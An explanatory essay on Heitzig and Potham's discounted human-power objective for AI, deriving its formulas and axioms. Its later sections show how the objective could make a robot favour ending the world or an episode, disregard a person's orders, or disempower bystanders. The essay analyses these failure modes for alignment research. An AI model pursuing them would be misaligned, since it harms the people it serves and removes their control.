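# Discounted long-term value functions for an AI system that weighs present and future human power

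## Human power as something an AI system can measure

A discounted long-term value function assigns one number to everything that may follow from a situation, counting later moments less than earlier ones. Economists use such functions to compare growth and climate policies, and AI researchers use them to train agents. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) applies them to human power, meaning people's ability to attain a wide range of goals. It proposes that an AI system should softly maximise this power, choosing better actions with higher probability but not always choosing the best one.

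A hypothetical case shows why such a system needs a rule about time. Four people live beside a river, and a robot with a boat will row any of them to any of four places on request. The robot could instead spend a month building a bridge. During that month each person could reach only two places, on foot, but afterwards each could reach eight. The robot must choose between giving people more options now and giving them more later. Before it can apply any rule for weighing the two, it needs a way to calculate a number for each person's options at each moment and a way to combine the four numbers into one.

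Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Potham, an independent researcher, have published two papers on how to do this. In the 2025 paper, they mostly say what they want the robot to do and then choose a formula with that effect. They also give learning algorithms and a small simulation. In the second, of August 2026, they turn many of those wishes into axioms and prove which formulas satisfy them, leaving algorithms for large worlds to later work. The measure of human power is essentially the same in both papers. The formulas below use the 2026 symbols, I for one person's power and 2^I, in place of the 2025 paper's W and X = 2^W.

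### States, actions and values

A state describes the world at one moment, including where the boat is, who is on each bank and how much of the bridge is built. Time moves in steps from one state to the next. In each state, the robot and the people can take certain actions, and a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The robot's world model describes the possible states, the available actions and the probabilities of the states that may follow.

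A reward is a number assigned to a single step. A value function gives each state the total reward expected from there on under a given policy. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* uses the standard example of a car that has to get up a mountain although gravity is stronger than its engine. The reward is −1 at every step until the car arrives, so it doesn't help in deciding where to drive. The value of a state is minus the number of steps still to go, which varies between states and can therefore guide the driver.

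A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its full value. Heitzig and Potham use two discount factors. The first, γ_h, is part of the measure of a person's power and discounts goals that take time to attain. The second, γ_r, discounts future human power when the robot sums it over time.

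The robot computes its own reward from how much power people have in each state, instead of receiving a reward from outside. The whole design therefore depends on how that power is measured.

### Why the robot does not guess what people want

Heitzig and Potham reject the more obvious design, in which the robot works out that one of the four people wants to go to the market and then rows her there. They argue that human preferences change and that observers cannot determine them from behaviour, so any prediction of them stays uncertain. They also consider designs that start from people's values or from a list of fundamental freedoms, which somebody would have to write. Both require the AI system to understand much more about what things mean to people.

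The robot calculates how many of a set of goals that a person might have are within their reach, without estimating which goal the person actually has. This mostly requires the structure of its world model, meaning which states can lead to which others and with what probability. A goal is a set of states, such as all those in which the person is at the market at noon.

The robot still needs a model of how people behave, including how reliably they pick the right action, what their habits are and what they expect of one another. Somebody or something also has to supply the set of possible goals. In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham concede that a poor choice of set can distort the measure, for instance when it contains many variants of one goal and few of another. A set that distinguishes fifty kinds of tea but only one kind of medical treatment would make a tea shop look more important than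 a hospital. They consider making every possible state a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a separate list. But in 2025 they had warned that single-state goals behave badly when someone refines the world model. The remedy seems to move the problem to that model, because whoever decides how finely it divides the world also decides what counts as many options.

### One person's power

The first quantity is capability, C. For a given person, goal and state, C is the discounted probability that the person attains the goal. If the state already belongs to the goal, C = 1. Otherwise C is γ_h times the expected C of the next state, and it is 0 if the person can never get there. Without discounting it is just a probability. (The 2025 version starts the discount one step later, which shifts some worked examples slightly.)

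The probability is that of a real, fallible person succeeding. The robot assumes that someone who wants to reach the market usually takes good actions for getting there but sometimes errs or follows habit, while everyone else, including the robot, follows their own policy. C for the market is therefore lower if the person is likely to take the wrong path or the robot is likely to refuse to row.

Individual power adds up capability over all the person's possible goals:

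I = log2 Σ C^ζ

Take four goals, each of which the person can attain for certain by choosing it. Each C is 1, the sum is 4, and log2 4 = 2 bits. Eight certain options give 3 bits, so every doubling adds one. (This ignores the discount for the step itself. With γ_h = 0.99 and ζ = 2, one step of delay would turn 2 bits into about 1.97, by arithmetic added here.)

The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how much reliability matters, and Heitzig and Potham require it to be greater than 1. They compare a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with a person who can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes. The first person's sum is 2. The second person has four possible goals but can attain any one of them with probability at most 1/2, so the sum is 4 × (1/2)^ζ. This is also 2 if ζ = 1, but only 1 if ζ = 2. The second person then has log2 1 = 0 bits, the same as somebody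 with no choice at all. A robot that uses this measure therefore has a reason to make outcomes reliable as well as numerous.

Power can also be negative. Suppose one of four outcomes will happen, each with probability 1/4, whatever the person does. With ζ = 2 the sum is 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, which gives −2 bits. Heitzig and Potham interpret this as "nature" having all the power. Over four outcomes the scale runs symmetrically from −2 to 2, which is one of their arguments for setting ζ = 2. They only suggest this value, since their axioms require only that ζ exceed 1.

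The 2026 proof derives the formula roughly as follows. If goals that a change leaves untouched should not affect whether the change is an improvement, the measure has to be built on a sum over goals. If multiplying every capability by the same factor should never alter which of two states ranks higher, each term has to be a power of C. A preference for reliable attainment then requires an exponent above 1. The logarithm comes from the condition that power should add across independent choices. For example, someone who can pick any of four meals and, separately, either of two walks has eight combinations, so 2 bits plus 1 bit should make 3 bits. The logarithm is the least consequential part because it never changes which of two states is better for a single person, and in 2025 Heitzig and Potham called their choice of outer transformation "somewhat arbitrary".

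### How this differs from "empowerment"

Empowerment is a well-known measure of control that does not depend on actual goals. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it as a single utility function for any organism or machine, to replace the ones that designers had to tune case by case. They drew the idea partly from the board game Othello, where play improved once players realised that it helps to have many moves available.

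Klyubin and colleagues' definition of empowerment treats acting as sending a message. An agent performs a sequence of n actions, and its sensors then give a reading. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the actions to the reading, which is the most information, in bits, that the reading can carry about the actions across all probability distributions over action sequences. It is zero when nothing the agent does affects what it senses. Control that the agent cannot sense does not count. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron fire; if you never perceive any result, you will never know that you have this control. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe empowerment as measuring both an agent's control over its environment and its ability to sense that control.

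Neither measure requires knowing anyone's actual goal, but only Heitzig and Potham's refers to possible goals, and the two can give conflicting results. The table compares them for a single choice in a world with four possible outcomes, where each outcome is a possible goal, the person never errs, and the sensors show the full outcome. The figures are calculated from the two definitions.

| Situation | Empowerment (bits) | I with ζ = 2 (bits) |
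|---|---|---|
| Any of four outcomes for certain | 2 | 2 |
| Either of two outcomes for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Either of two coin tosses, with different outcomes | 1 | 0 |
| One fixed outcome | 0 | 0 |
| Four equally likely outcomes, no influence | 0 | −2 |

In the third row, the outcome gives one full bit of information by revealing which coin the person tossed. But a person who wanted one particular outcome gets it only half the time. Empowerment is high whenever outcomes reveal people's actions, which is slightly different from people getting what they want.

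For a single choice by a fully rational person, Heitzig and Potham prove that empowerment never exceeds I when ζ = 1. For larger ζ, I is an upper bound on a modified empowerment, which subtracts (ζ − 1) times the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known. In the coin-toss row, this modified empowerment is 1 − 1 = 0, which equals I. For decisions over many steps, they only conjecture a similar result.

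A bigger practical difference appears when people make mistakes. Suppose the robot can offer a menu of k options, each leading to a different goal, and the person picks the one they want with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where a larger β means fewer errors. Heitzig and Potham show that I is highest at about k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is 19 options for β = 3 and ζ = 2. With these values, the power is 1.6 bits for a menu of 4, 2.4 bits for 19 and only 1.5 bits for 100, because with 100 options the person picks the right one about one time in six. Channel capacity, which assumes an ideal sender, keeps growing with the menu and reaches 6.6 bits at 100 options. A robot that never stops adding options is clearly the worse assistant, though the figure of 19 is only as reliable as the error formula's description of people.

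### Everybody's power at one moment

Measuring one person's power is not enough, because a robot can help one person by getting in another's way. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this in small simulated grids, where an assistant that could move boxes learned to increase one user's empowerment while a bystander pursued their own goals. The study used a variant of empowerment that measures the influence of a person's actual behaviour, not the maximum influence they could have. Compared with a reference assistant, the trained one reduced the bystander's empowerment in between 27% and 96% of the generated grids, depending on the conditions. These percentages can't be assumed to hold in an office, because the grids contained only boxes and walls and the bystanders never adapted. The mechanism is more likely to carry over, because it requires only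 that the assistant's objective leave out the bystander.

Heitzig and Potham put everyone into the objective. Present aggregate power is

P = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξI)

with the sum running over people. Each person adds a term that grows as their power shrinks. With ξ (xi) equal to 1, somebody with 10 bits adds about 0.001, somebody with 0 bits adds 1 and somebody with −2 bits adds 4. The sum is thus a measure of how much power people lack, and the minus sign turns it round. By arithmetic added here, two people with 1 bit each give P = 0, whereas one person with 0 bits and another with 10 give a P just below 0. The second pair has five times as many bits between them and still ranks lower.

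A larger ξ gives more weight to the least powerful people. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 because then no gain to another person who already has at least 1 bit of power can make up for taking away someone's last binary choice, which lowers their power from 1 bit to 0. Ordinary losses can still be offset. If one person loses one of a large number k of certain options, giving two more to someone else who has k makes up for it, as does giving five more to someone who has 2k.

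That protection is weaker than it sounds. Heitzig and Potham prove in the 2026 paper that gains to k other people who start with 1 bit each cannot make up for the loss of someone's last binary choice, so long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. For ξ = 1, the guarantee covers gains to only one other person. If three people have 1 bit each, P is −0.58; if one drops to 0 bits and the other two rise to 3 bits, P rises to −0.32. Extending the guarantee to a million beneficiaries would require a ξ of about 20 (again, arithmetic added here). Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the inequality aversion they build in may already look extreme to some readers, and defend it by appeal to minimal individual rights. For a system that affects whole populations, it may instead be too weak.

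P also falls with each additional person, however much power that person has, because everyone adds a positive term to the sum. For example, four people with 2 bits each give P = 0, while eight such people give P = −1. Heitzig and Potham expect questions of population ethics to come up in very large settings, and this property would raise such questions.

The number is easy to use when the group is fixed. In the river example, with ξ = 1 and all trips certain, the ferry gives each of the four people 2 bits, so P = 0. While the robot builds the bridge, each person has 1 bit and P = −1. Once the bridge stands, each has 3 bits and P = 1. The formula ranks these three moments, but it does not determine whether a month at −1 followed by years at 1 is better than staying at 0 throughout.

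## Adding up human power over time

To compare the bridge with the ferry, the robot has to turn a whole sequence of P values into one number. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham do this with a discounted sum. Each state s has a reward

U(s) = −2^(−ηP(s))

and the value of the starting state s₀ is the expected total of these rewards, discounted by γ_r:

V(s₀) = E Σ γ_r^t U(s_t), for t = 0, 1, 2, ...

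E is the average over all possible trajectories (sequences of states), weighted by their probability under the world model and everyone's policies. Every reward is negative, so it is easier to think of 2^(−ηP) as a penalty that the robot tries to keep low. The parameter η (eta) sets how steeply the penalty rises as power falls. With η = 1, the penalty at a given moment is 1/2 if P = 1, 1 if P = 0 and 2 if P = −1.

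Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, put the same sum inside a logarithm and add a parameter ρ (rho) for uncertainty:

L(s_t) = −log2 E (Σ γ_r^(u−t) 2^(−ηP(s_u)))^ρ

where u runs over all moments from t onwards. If ρ = 1, the quantity after the logarithm sign is just −V, so L = −log2(−V) and V = −2^(−L). V rises whenever L rises, and the two rank states alike.

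This calculation covers three months of the river example, with η = 1 and, for convenience, γ_r = 0.9 per month. P stays at 0 with the ferry, while with the bridge it is −1 and then 1. The arithmetic is not from the papers.

| | Month 0 | Month 1 | Month 2 | V | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | | |
| Ferry, P | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Ferry, weighted cost | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | −2.71 | −1.44 |
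| Bridge, P | −1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Bridge, weighted cost | 2 | 0.45 | 0.405 | −2.855 | −1.51 |

Over three months the ferry is slightly better on both scales. A fourth month reverses this, with V at −3.22 for the bridge and −3.44 for the ferry.

Heitzig and Potham give L in bits, like P. Differences in L are meaningful, but its level is hard to interpret because it depends heavily on how many moments the robot has added up. If power stays constant forever and ρ = 1, the formula reduces to L = ηP + log2(1 − γ_r). With γ_r = 0.99, the second term is −6.64, so if η = ξ = 1, one person who always has 1 bit of power gives an L of −5.64.

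### What the axioms about time force

The 2026 paper derives the sum from eight axioms, T1 to T8. They concern T, the power of one trajectory before accounting for uncertainty.

Under T1, which Heitzig and Potham call "momentism", T depends only on the sequence of P values, so it ignores who was weak at which moment. Suppose one person has 1 bit and another has 3. P next month is the same whether or not they swap places, so T is the same too. An appendix describes the opposite order, which combines each person's power over time first and then combines people. With ξ = 2, η = 1 and two equally weighted months, that order gives 0.36 bits if they swap and −0.09 bits if they don't, by this report's own calculation. The two orders agree when ξ = η = ρ = 1 and everyone has the same discount factor, because either way the robot adds 2^(−I) over all people and all moments. Heitzig and Potham combine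 people first for what they call pragmatic reasons. For example, this order lets the robot treat −2^(−ηP) as a reward in standard learning methods, and it is more common in growth and climate economics.

T2 makes T continuous and strictly increasing, so more power at any moment always helps. T3 is an independence condition. If two trajectories have the same P at some moment, that shared value must not affect which of them ranks higher. By a theorem of Gérard Debreu, T1 to T3 together force a sum with one term for each moment, though the formula for the term may still differ between moments. Because each moment counts without regard to its neighbours, the robot can't give separate weight to whether power is rising or falling, or to how long a bad spell lasts, even though people might care about these things.

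The geometric weights come from T5, prefix independence, which requires that adding the same moment to the start of two trajectories not reverse their ranking. A robot with monthly weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.36 would violate this when comparing two months at P = 0 with one month at 1 followed by one at −1. If the comparison starts now, the total penalties are 1.9 and 2.3, so the robot prefers the steady option. If it starts a month from now, they are 1.26 and 1.17, so the robot prefers the uneven one. The robot would therefore make a plan and abandon it a month later without having learnt anything new. Avoiding all such reversals requires each weight to be the same multiple, γ_r, of the one before. Heitzig and Potham take this step from a result that the economist Tjalling Koopmans published in 1960.

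At this point γ_r could still be 1 or more. T6, impatience, requires that T increase when a higher value of P swaps places with a lower value just before it, which implies γ_r < 1. T6 simply assumes that earlier power is worth more, and one can accept the other axioms while doubting it.

T7 determines the shape of the cost. If people's capability for every goal shrinks by the same factor, P falls by the same number of bits at every moment, and T7 requires that this uniform fall not change the ranking of trajectories. The exponential cost satisfies T7 because lowering every P by one bit multiplies every cost by 2^η, which preserves the ranking. It follows from a 1959 result by Johann Pfanzagl that only three forms satisfy T7: a plain sum of P values, an exponential with η > 0 and an exponential with η < 0. The axiom is stronger than its motivation suggests, because it means that the robot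 makes the same trade between a bit now and a bit later whether people have 2 bits each or 20. One could reasonably think that a loss matters less when people have many options.

The three forms treat uneven power differently. Without discounting, two moments at P = 0 have the same plain sum, 0, as one at −1 and one at 1. With η = 1, the uneven pair totals −2.5 and the even pair −2, so the robot prefers the even pair. With η = −1, the totals are 2.5 and 2, so it prefers the uneven pair. Heitzig and Potham choose η > 0 to give the robot an incentive to reduce differences in power over time.

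The paper presents this as a choice among three possibilities, but T4 seems to rule out two of them. T4 ("disempowerment focus") requires that adding a final state in which everybody has infinite power change nothing. In the paper's proof, this means that a moment's contribution must approach zero as power grows without limit. Under the plain sum and the form with η < 0, the contribution grows without limit instead. Only η > 0 satisfies T4, so a designer who wanted to be neutral about uneven power would have to give up T4 as well.

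The last axiom, T8, fixes the logarithm around the sum. In a one-step world with one person, power should again add across independent choices. Heitzig and Potham don't demand this for longer trajectories, since it would conflict with disliking uneven power over time. The result is

T = −log2 Σ γ_r^(u−t) 2^(−ηP(s_u))

and the logarithm has no effect on which of two certain trajectories is better.

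### Uncertainty and the choice of ρ

The robot rarely knows which trajectory will follow from an action. Five further axioms, L1 to L5, extend T to a function L that covers this case. L1 lets L depend only on the probabilities of the different T values, and L2 makes it continuous and increasing. L3, another independence condition, requires that a possibility two options share with equal probability not affect the choice between them. As in von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected-utility theory, this forces an average over a transformed T. L4 repeats the condition on uniform losses of capability and again leaves a linear form and two exponentials. L5 repeats the adding-up condition for one-step worlds and again gives a logarithm.

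Heitzig and Potham choose the exponential with ρ > 0 because they want the robot to reduce uncertainty. Suppose a coin toss decides between a trajectory with a total discounted cost of 2 and one with a total of 8. With ρ = 1, this gamble is as bad as a certain cost of 5, the ordinary average. With ρ = 2, it is as bad as a certain 5.83, so the robot would accept a higher certain cost to avoid it. With ρ = 1/2, it is as bad as a certain 4.5. (These figures, too, are calculated from the formula.) Measured in bits, the two trajectories have T values of −1 and −3. The midpoint of −2 corresponds to a cost of 4, so a robot with ρ = 1 is risk-averse over bits, although it is risk-neutral over cost.

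A designer could in principle set ρ by asking how cautious the robot should be about rare disasters. In practice there is a strong reason to leave it at 1, because this is the only value for which L satisfies a Bellman equation, the standard relation between the value of a state and the values of the states that may follow it. With V = −2^(−L), the equation is

V(s) = −2^(−ηP(s)) + γ_r E V(s′)

where s′ is the next state. If s is a terminal state, with nothing after it, only the first term remains. The equation holds because every later cost in V(s) carries at least one factor of γ_r. Take that factor out, and what is left is the value of the next state, averaged over what that state might be.

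The robot can thus work backwards from the end. In the bridge example, the value from the last month onward is −0.5. From the month before, it is −0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.95, and from the first month, it is −2 − 0.9 × 0.95 = −2.855, as in the table. The robot never has to list whole trajectories, whose number can grow exponentially with their length.

With ρ = 2 this fails, as an example constructed here shows. One state leads to a certain future cost of 5. Another leads to a cost of 7 or 1 with equal probability. The average squared cost is 25 in both cases, so the two states have the same L. If a moment with a cost of 1 comes before each state and γ_r = 0.9, the average squared total is 30.25 for the certain future and 28.45 for the gamble. The preceding states therefore differ in L even though their successors do not, so no formula that uses only L(s′) can recover L(s). A robot with ρ = 2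 would also prefer the gamble in advance but be indifferent on reaching the choice, unless it remembered the costs already incurred.

The 2025 paper has no ρ. In it, Heitzig and Potham take expectations, on the ground that standard axioms suggest doing so. Including ρ shows that the robot's attitude to risk is a separate value judgement, but as long as step-by-step computation is needed, the designer has to make that judgement according to what is convenient to compute.

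### How a trajectory ends

The axioms apply to trajectories of different lengths. Because every term is negative, a trajectory that stops early has fewer negative terms to add up, and a designer has to deal with this. The following calculation, which is not in the papers, shows the effect. Suppose there is one person, with η = ξ = 1 and γ_r = 0.99. If the world is in a terminal state where the person has 0 bits, there is a single term of −1, so V = −1. If the person instead has 1 bit forever, each step contributes −1/2 before discounting, so V = −0.5/0.01 = −50. The value function therefore ranks the end of the world above a world in which the person always has a choice between two options.

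Continuing beats stopping at 0 bits only if the person has more than log2 100 = 6.64 bits, or more than a hundred certain options, at every step. With γ_r = 0.999, the threshold rises to about 10 bits, or a thousand options, so a more far-sighted robot has a stronger incentive to stop. Soft maximisation gives little protection, because the robot's relative probability of choosing an action depends on the ratio of the actions' long-term values, raised to the power β_r. At β_r = 5, the value used in the 2025 simulation, a robot that could either end the world next step or leave the person with 1 bit forever would favour ending it by about 300 million to one.

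In practice, the ending is more likely to be the end of a training episode, or the point where a world model stops because its designer saw no need to describe what came next. The robot would then have a reason to steer towards that point.

The problem comes from T4. If adding one final state with infinite power for everybody doesn't change a trajectory's score, adding a thousand doesn't either. A trajectory that stops therefore scores the same as one that continues with everybody all-powerful. This is harmless if all trajectories have the same length, but it is a serious flaw if the robot can influence the length.

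Researchers in reinforcement learning know this effect well. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly and maximises total reward. They defined death as the point after which the agent perceives nothing and does nothing, and proved that it is equivalent to entering a state that repeats forever with a reward of 0. If all rewards are non-negative, the agent avoids certain immediate death whenever an alternative offers positive reward, but if all rewards are negative, it seeks death. Shifting the reward scale from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 can therefore turn an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it, although adding a constant to every reward normally leaves an agent's behaviour unchanged. The same arithmetic applies to Heitzig and Potham's formula, where the trajectory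 of the whole world ends and the agent need not die.

The effect also appears in working systems. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) examined agents that learn from demonstrations and get their rewards from a classifier trained to distinguish their behaviour from the expert's. These methods implicitly gave a reward of 0 after the end of an episode. Agents therefore had an incentive to loop near the expert's path and keep collecting reward if rewards could never be negative, and to end the episode early if every step carried a penalty. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, isolates the error in a three-state world where an agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to the third and end the episode. Each step gives +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so an algorithm with a built-in bias towards ending early does badly on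 the first and well on the second. Heitzig and Potham's robot faces something like the second version, except that the behaviour that scores well is behaviour nobody wants.

Using both positive and negative rewards does not reliably remove the two distortions, because the sign of the rewards matters less than how they compare with what the agent gets after the episode ends. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the distortions "survival bias" and "termination bias" and presents real-valued rewards as a way to overcome both. But Kostrikov and colleagues had already reported that a method with rewards of both signs still commonly produced agents that finished early. At the start of training, the classifier easily recognises an unskilled agent, so the rewards tend to be negative and the agent can do better by stopping and receiving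 0.

Kostrikov and colleagues therefore gave the state after an episode ends its own reward, which the agent learns from demonstrations and keeps adding up forever. The same approach is simpler for human power, because the robot can calculate how much power people have in a dead end. The designer replaces the terminal state with one that leads only to itself. If people's aggregate power there is P, its value is −2^(−ηP)/(1 − γ_r). In the one-person example, staying at 0 bits forever gives V = −1/0.01 = −100, which is worse than the −50 for 1 bit forever. With this change, continuing is better than the dead end whenever it gives people more power, even slightly more.

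This seems to remove the problem completely for a fixed group of people under the 2026 definitions. Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to at least one possible goal, which keeps each person's power at 0 bits or above. (Negative values arise in one-off choices where only the outcomes count as goals.) A permanent state in which everybody has 0 bits is therefore the worst possible future, and the robot has no reason to seek it. Adding 1 to every term in the one-person example would produce the same ranking, since every term would then be 0 or above and stopping would add no extra value. But the robot's soft choice rule raises costs to a power and works only if they are positive, so the persisting state is the cleaner solution.

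The papers' examples already use persisting states. In the 2025 supplement, a robot can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. The coma state leads only to itself, and staying alive is the one remaining goal, so the person has 0 bits of power. The example uses γ_r = 0.99 and a person with about 100 attainable goals when awake. Staying awake forever then gives a total penalty of 0.01/0.01 = 1, and the persisting coma gives a penalty of 100. If Heitzig and Potham had made the coma a terminal state, its penalty would also have been 1, and the robot would have been indifferent between the two (this comparison is this report's addition). Their examples with a "destroy" button also use a persisting state for the destroyed robot, in which the person keeps whatever power they have without the robot.

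However, none of the 2026 paper's axioms requires states that lead back to themselves. Its formal framework excludes them because it assumes a finite world without cycles, in which every trajectory reaches a terminal state. To stay within the framework, a designer can let all trajectories run to the same distant final date and copy the dead end once for every remaining step. With γ_r = 0.99, about 460 copies give 99% of the negative value of an endless dead end. Alternatively, the designer can assign the total −2^(−ηP)/(1 − γ_r) directly to the dead end and leave the rest of the computation unchanged.

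Persisting states solve the problem only if the people in them stay in the sum. Four people with 2 bits each have P = 0, and keeping them there forever gives V = −100. If one of them dies and the world model drops that person from the sum, the cost per step falls to 0.75 and V rises to −75, so the death looks like an improvement. If the model keeps the dead person at 0 bits, V falls to −175. Both papers sum over a fixed set of people, which amounts to keeping the dead at 0 bits, but the designer of a world model that tracks a real population would have to build this in deliberately. With η = 1, a person who died before the robot acts adds the same cost to every option and so doesn't affect its choice. With any other η, the dead do affect how the robot trades off the power of the living over time.

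## Why optimising power at the start differs from optimising the whole course

In a 2025 table of design choices, Heitzig and Potham write that the robot should act on V(s₀), the discounted sum over the whole course of the world, and "not just" on U(s₀), the reward for people's power at the starting state, because it should care about later power as well as current power. But power at the starting state already depends on what people can attain later, so it isn't clear at first what the sum adds.

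### Three targets

A robot could optimise human power at the starting state, choosing a complete plan for its own future behaviour and judging that plan only by how much power it gives people now. It could instead optimise power at the next state, judging each action by the value of P it leads to. It could also optimise the discounted sum of present and future power.

The next-state target is what the papers' robot pursues as γ_r approaches 0. In both papers, the robot scores an action by the long-term value of the state that follows, and with γ_r near 0 that value contains almost nothing except the next state's power. (The 2025 formula also multiplies every score by γ_r, so at exactly 0 all actions would score the same. The 2026 formula leaves this factor out, which changes nothing for positive γ_r.)

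All three targets take account of the future, because a person's capability C covers goals that take time. A goal that the person is certain to attain in n steps has C = γ_h^n. With γ_h = 0.99 and ζ = 2, such a goal 35 steps away still adds about half as much to the sum inside I as a goal already attained. If a step is a day, even a robot with γ_r = 0 has a clear reason not to destroy a bridge that people will need next month, because that would reduce their power today.

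A robot that optimises power only at the start gives no weight to whether people still have choices after they reach a goal. Once a person reaches a goal, C is 1 and nothing that happens later changes it. γ_h determines how much less a goal counts when it takes longer to attain, while γ_r determines how much weight the robot gives to what people will be able to attain from later states. A designer can set them independently. With a high γ_h and a low γ_r, the robot values long projects that people could start now but gives little weight to their freedom afterwards. With a low γ_h and a high γ_r, it favours people having quick options at every moment, far into the future, and gives little weight to slow goals.

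### Four outcomes in one choice or two

Suppose the robot by the river can take a person to any of four places, two upstream and two downstream, with no way back. It can ask for the destination at once, or it can first ask "upstream or downstream?" and let the person pick between the two places there one step later. The person never makes mistakes, only the four places count as goals, γ_h = 0.99 and ζ = 2. This example and its arithmetic are added here and don't come from the papers.

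With one choice, the person can reach each place in one step, so I = log2(4 × 0.99²) = 1.971 bits. With two choices, each place takes two steps, so I = log2(4 × 0.99⁴) = 1.942 bits. After the final choice, the person has 0 bits, because they have attained one goal and can't attain any other.

| Power in bits | Moment 0 | Moment 1 | Moment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice among four | 1.971 | 0 | 0 |
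| Two choices between two | 1.942 | 0.971 | 0 |

A robot that maximises starting power prefers the single choice because it is faster. The difference is only 0.029 bits, but nothing offsets it, because the robot doesn't count the 0.971 bits that the person would still have at moment 1 under the other option.

With η = ξ = 1, the discounted penalties are 0.2551 + γ_r + γ_r² if the person makes one choice and 0.2603 + 0.5102γ_r + γ_r² if they make two. The second total is lower once γ_r exceeds about 0.011. At γ_r = 0.99 the totals are 2.23 and 1.75. Even a very short-sighted robot that minimises this sum would let the person decide in two stages.

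The next-state target can favour either procedure, depending on when the robot decides, even though the person's situation is the same. If the robot settles the procedure at moment 0, as the person makes the first choice, it prefers two choices, because they score 0.971 bits and the single choice scores 0. If it has to announce the procedure one step earlier, the next state is moment 0, and it prefers the single choice, by 1.971 bits to 1.942.

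Both courses must run for the same number of moments because of the bias towards early endings. If the single choice ended the course at moment 1, the robot would prefer that choice for any γ_r above about 0.48.

The example also depends on what counts as a goal. Strictly, it breaks the 2026 requirement that every state belong to some possible goal, since the person isn't at any of the four places until the end. Adding one goal, "not yet decided", satisfies the requirement and leaves the ranking by starting power unchanged, with 2.30 bits for one choice and 2.28 for two. But if every state is a separate goal, an option that Heitzig and Potham also consider, being upstream or downstream counts as a goal in itself. The ranking then reverses, with 2.30 bits for one choice and 2.77 for two.

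The sum is still needed even with a rich set of goals, because C assumes that a person keeps the same goal until they attain it. Real people change their minds, and in the 2025 simulation the person's goal changed with probability 0.01 at each step. Suppose the person forms a new wish just after the first answer, with each of the four places equally likely. If that was their only choice, they are at the place they now want with probability 1/4, whereas a second choice would let them satisfy the new wish with probability 1/2. Power at moment 1 includes this benefit of being able to reconsider, but a robot that considers only power at moment 0 does not count it.

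### Power now depends on what the robot does later

In the river example, the robot did whatever the procedure required. But in general, C depends on what the robot will do, so people's power in a state changes with the robot's later policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the reward for a state as fixed, so the best plan from the start is also the best plan from every state it leads to, and the robot can find it by working backwards with the Bellman equation. When rewards depend on later behaviour, the best plan from the start may be one that the robot later has no reason to carry out.

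A minimal example has one person and two final outcomes, A and B. At moment 0 the person orders the robot to bring about one of them. At moment 1 the robot brings about A or B, and after that nobody has any choices left. Only A and B are goals, ζ = 2, and delays don't matter to the person (γ_h is close enough to 1 to leave out).

At moment 1, the robot compares the state after A with the state after B. The person has 0 bits of power in both. The person's earlier order affects neither score, so the soft choice rule gives each action probability 1/2, whatever the values of β_r and γ_r. At moment 0, a person who wants A therefore gets it half the time, and so does a person who wants B. Their power is log2(2 × 1/4) = −1 bit. If the robot were bound to obey, both capabilities would be 1 and the power would be 1 bit.

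| Robot's behaviour | Bits before the order | Bits after the order | Bits after the action | Total penalty (γ_r = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does as ordered | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.47 |
| Always does A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.97 |
| Picks at random | −1 | −1 | 0 | 4.96 |

The equations make the robot pick at random, even though, judged from moment 0, obeying is the best plan and picking at random is worse than ignoring the person. A larger γ_r doesn't help, because the two futures the robot compares at moment 1 are equally good at every later moment.

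In most real situations, A and B would leave people with different amounts of power, which makes obedience even less likely. If A leads to a state whose L is one bit higher, a robot with β_r = 5 favours A by 32 to 1, even when the person has just ordered B.

The robot may have a forward-looking reason to obey, because people may stop giving orders to a robot that disregards them. Heitzig and Potham allow for this by letting the model of human behaviour include how people adapt to the robot's past actions. But if only the orders are at stake, this reason disappears in a world with a last order, and the 2026 framework assumes a finite world. At the last order, the robot picks at random regardless of what it did earlier, so the person's trust has no value at that point. The robot then has no reason to protect that trust at the order before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first order.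 Trust would give the robot a reason to obey only if it also affected something other than orders. For instance, a person who lost trust might stop using the boat entirely, and so lose options that don't depend on orders.

### An old problem in economics

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the planner will later want to depart from it even though nothing unexpected has happened. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) studied a consumer who divides a fixed stock of consumption over a period and can revise the division as time passes. He proved that the consumer sticks to the original plan only if they discount at one constant rate, which is the same condition that prefix independence imposes on the robot. Strotz calls a consumer who discounts differently and doesn't notice the resulting inconsistency a spendthrift.

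Heitzig and Potham's robot meets this condition, so its inconsistency has a different cause. The benefit of obeying comes mostly in the moment before the order, when the person can still choose either outcome. By the time the robot has to act, that moment has passed and is no longer in the sum.

Strotz describes two strategies for someone who knows they will be inconsistent. They can restrict their future behaviour, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for departing from the plan. Or they can choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. The papers' equations use the second strategy. The robot first works out what it will do at the end, then takes this as given when it calculates people's earlier power. It can therefore accurately predict that it will disobey, and calculate how much power the person will lose as a result, but still have no reason at moment 1 to behave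 differently.

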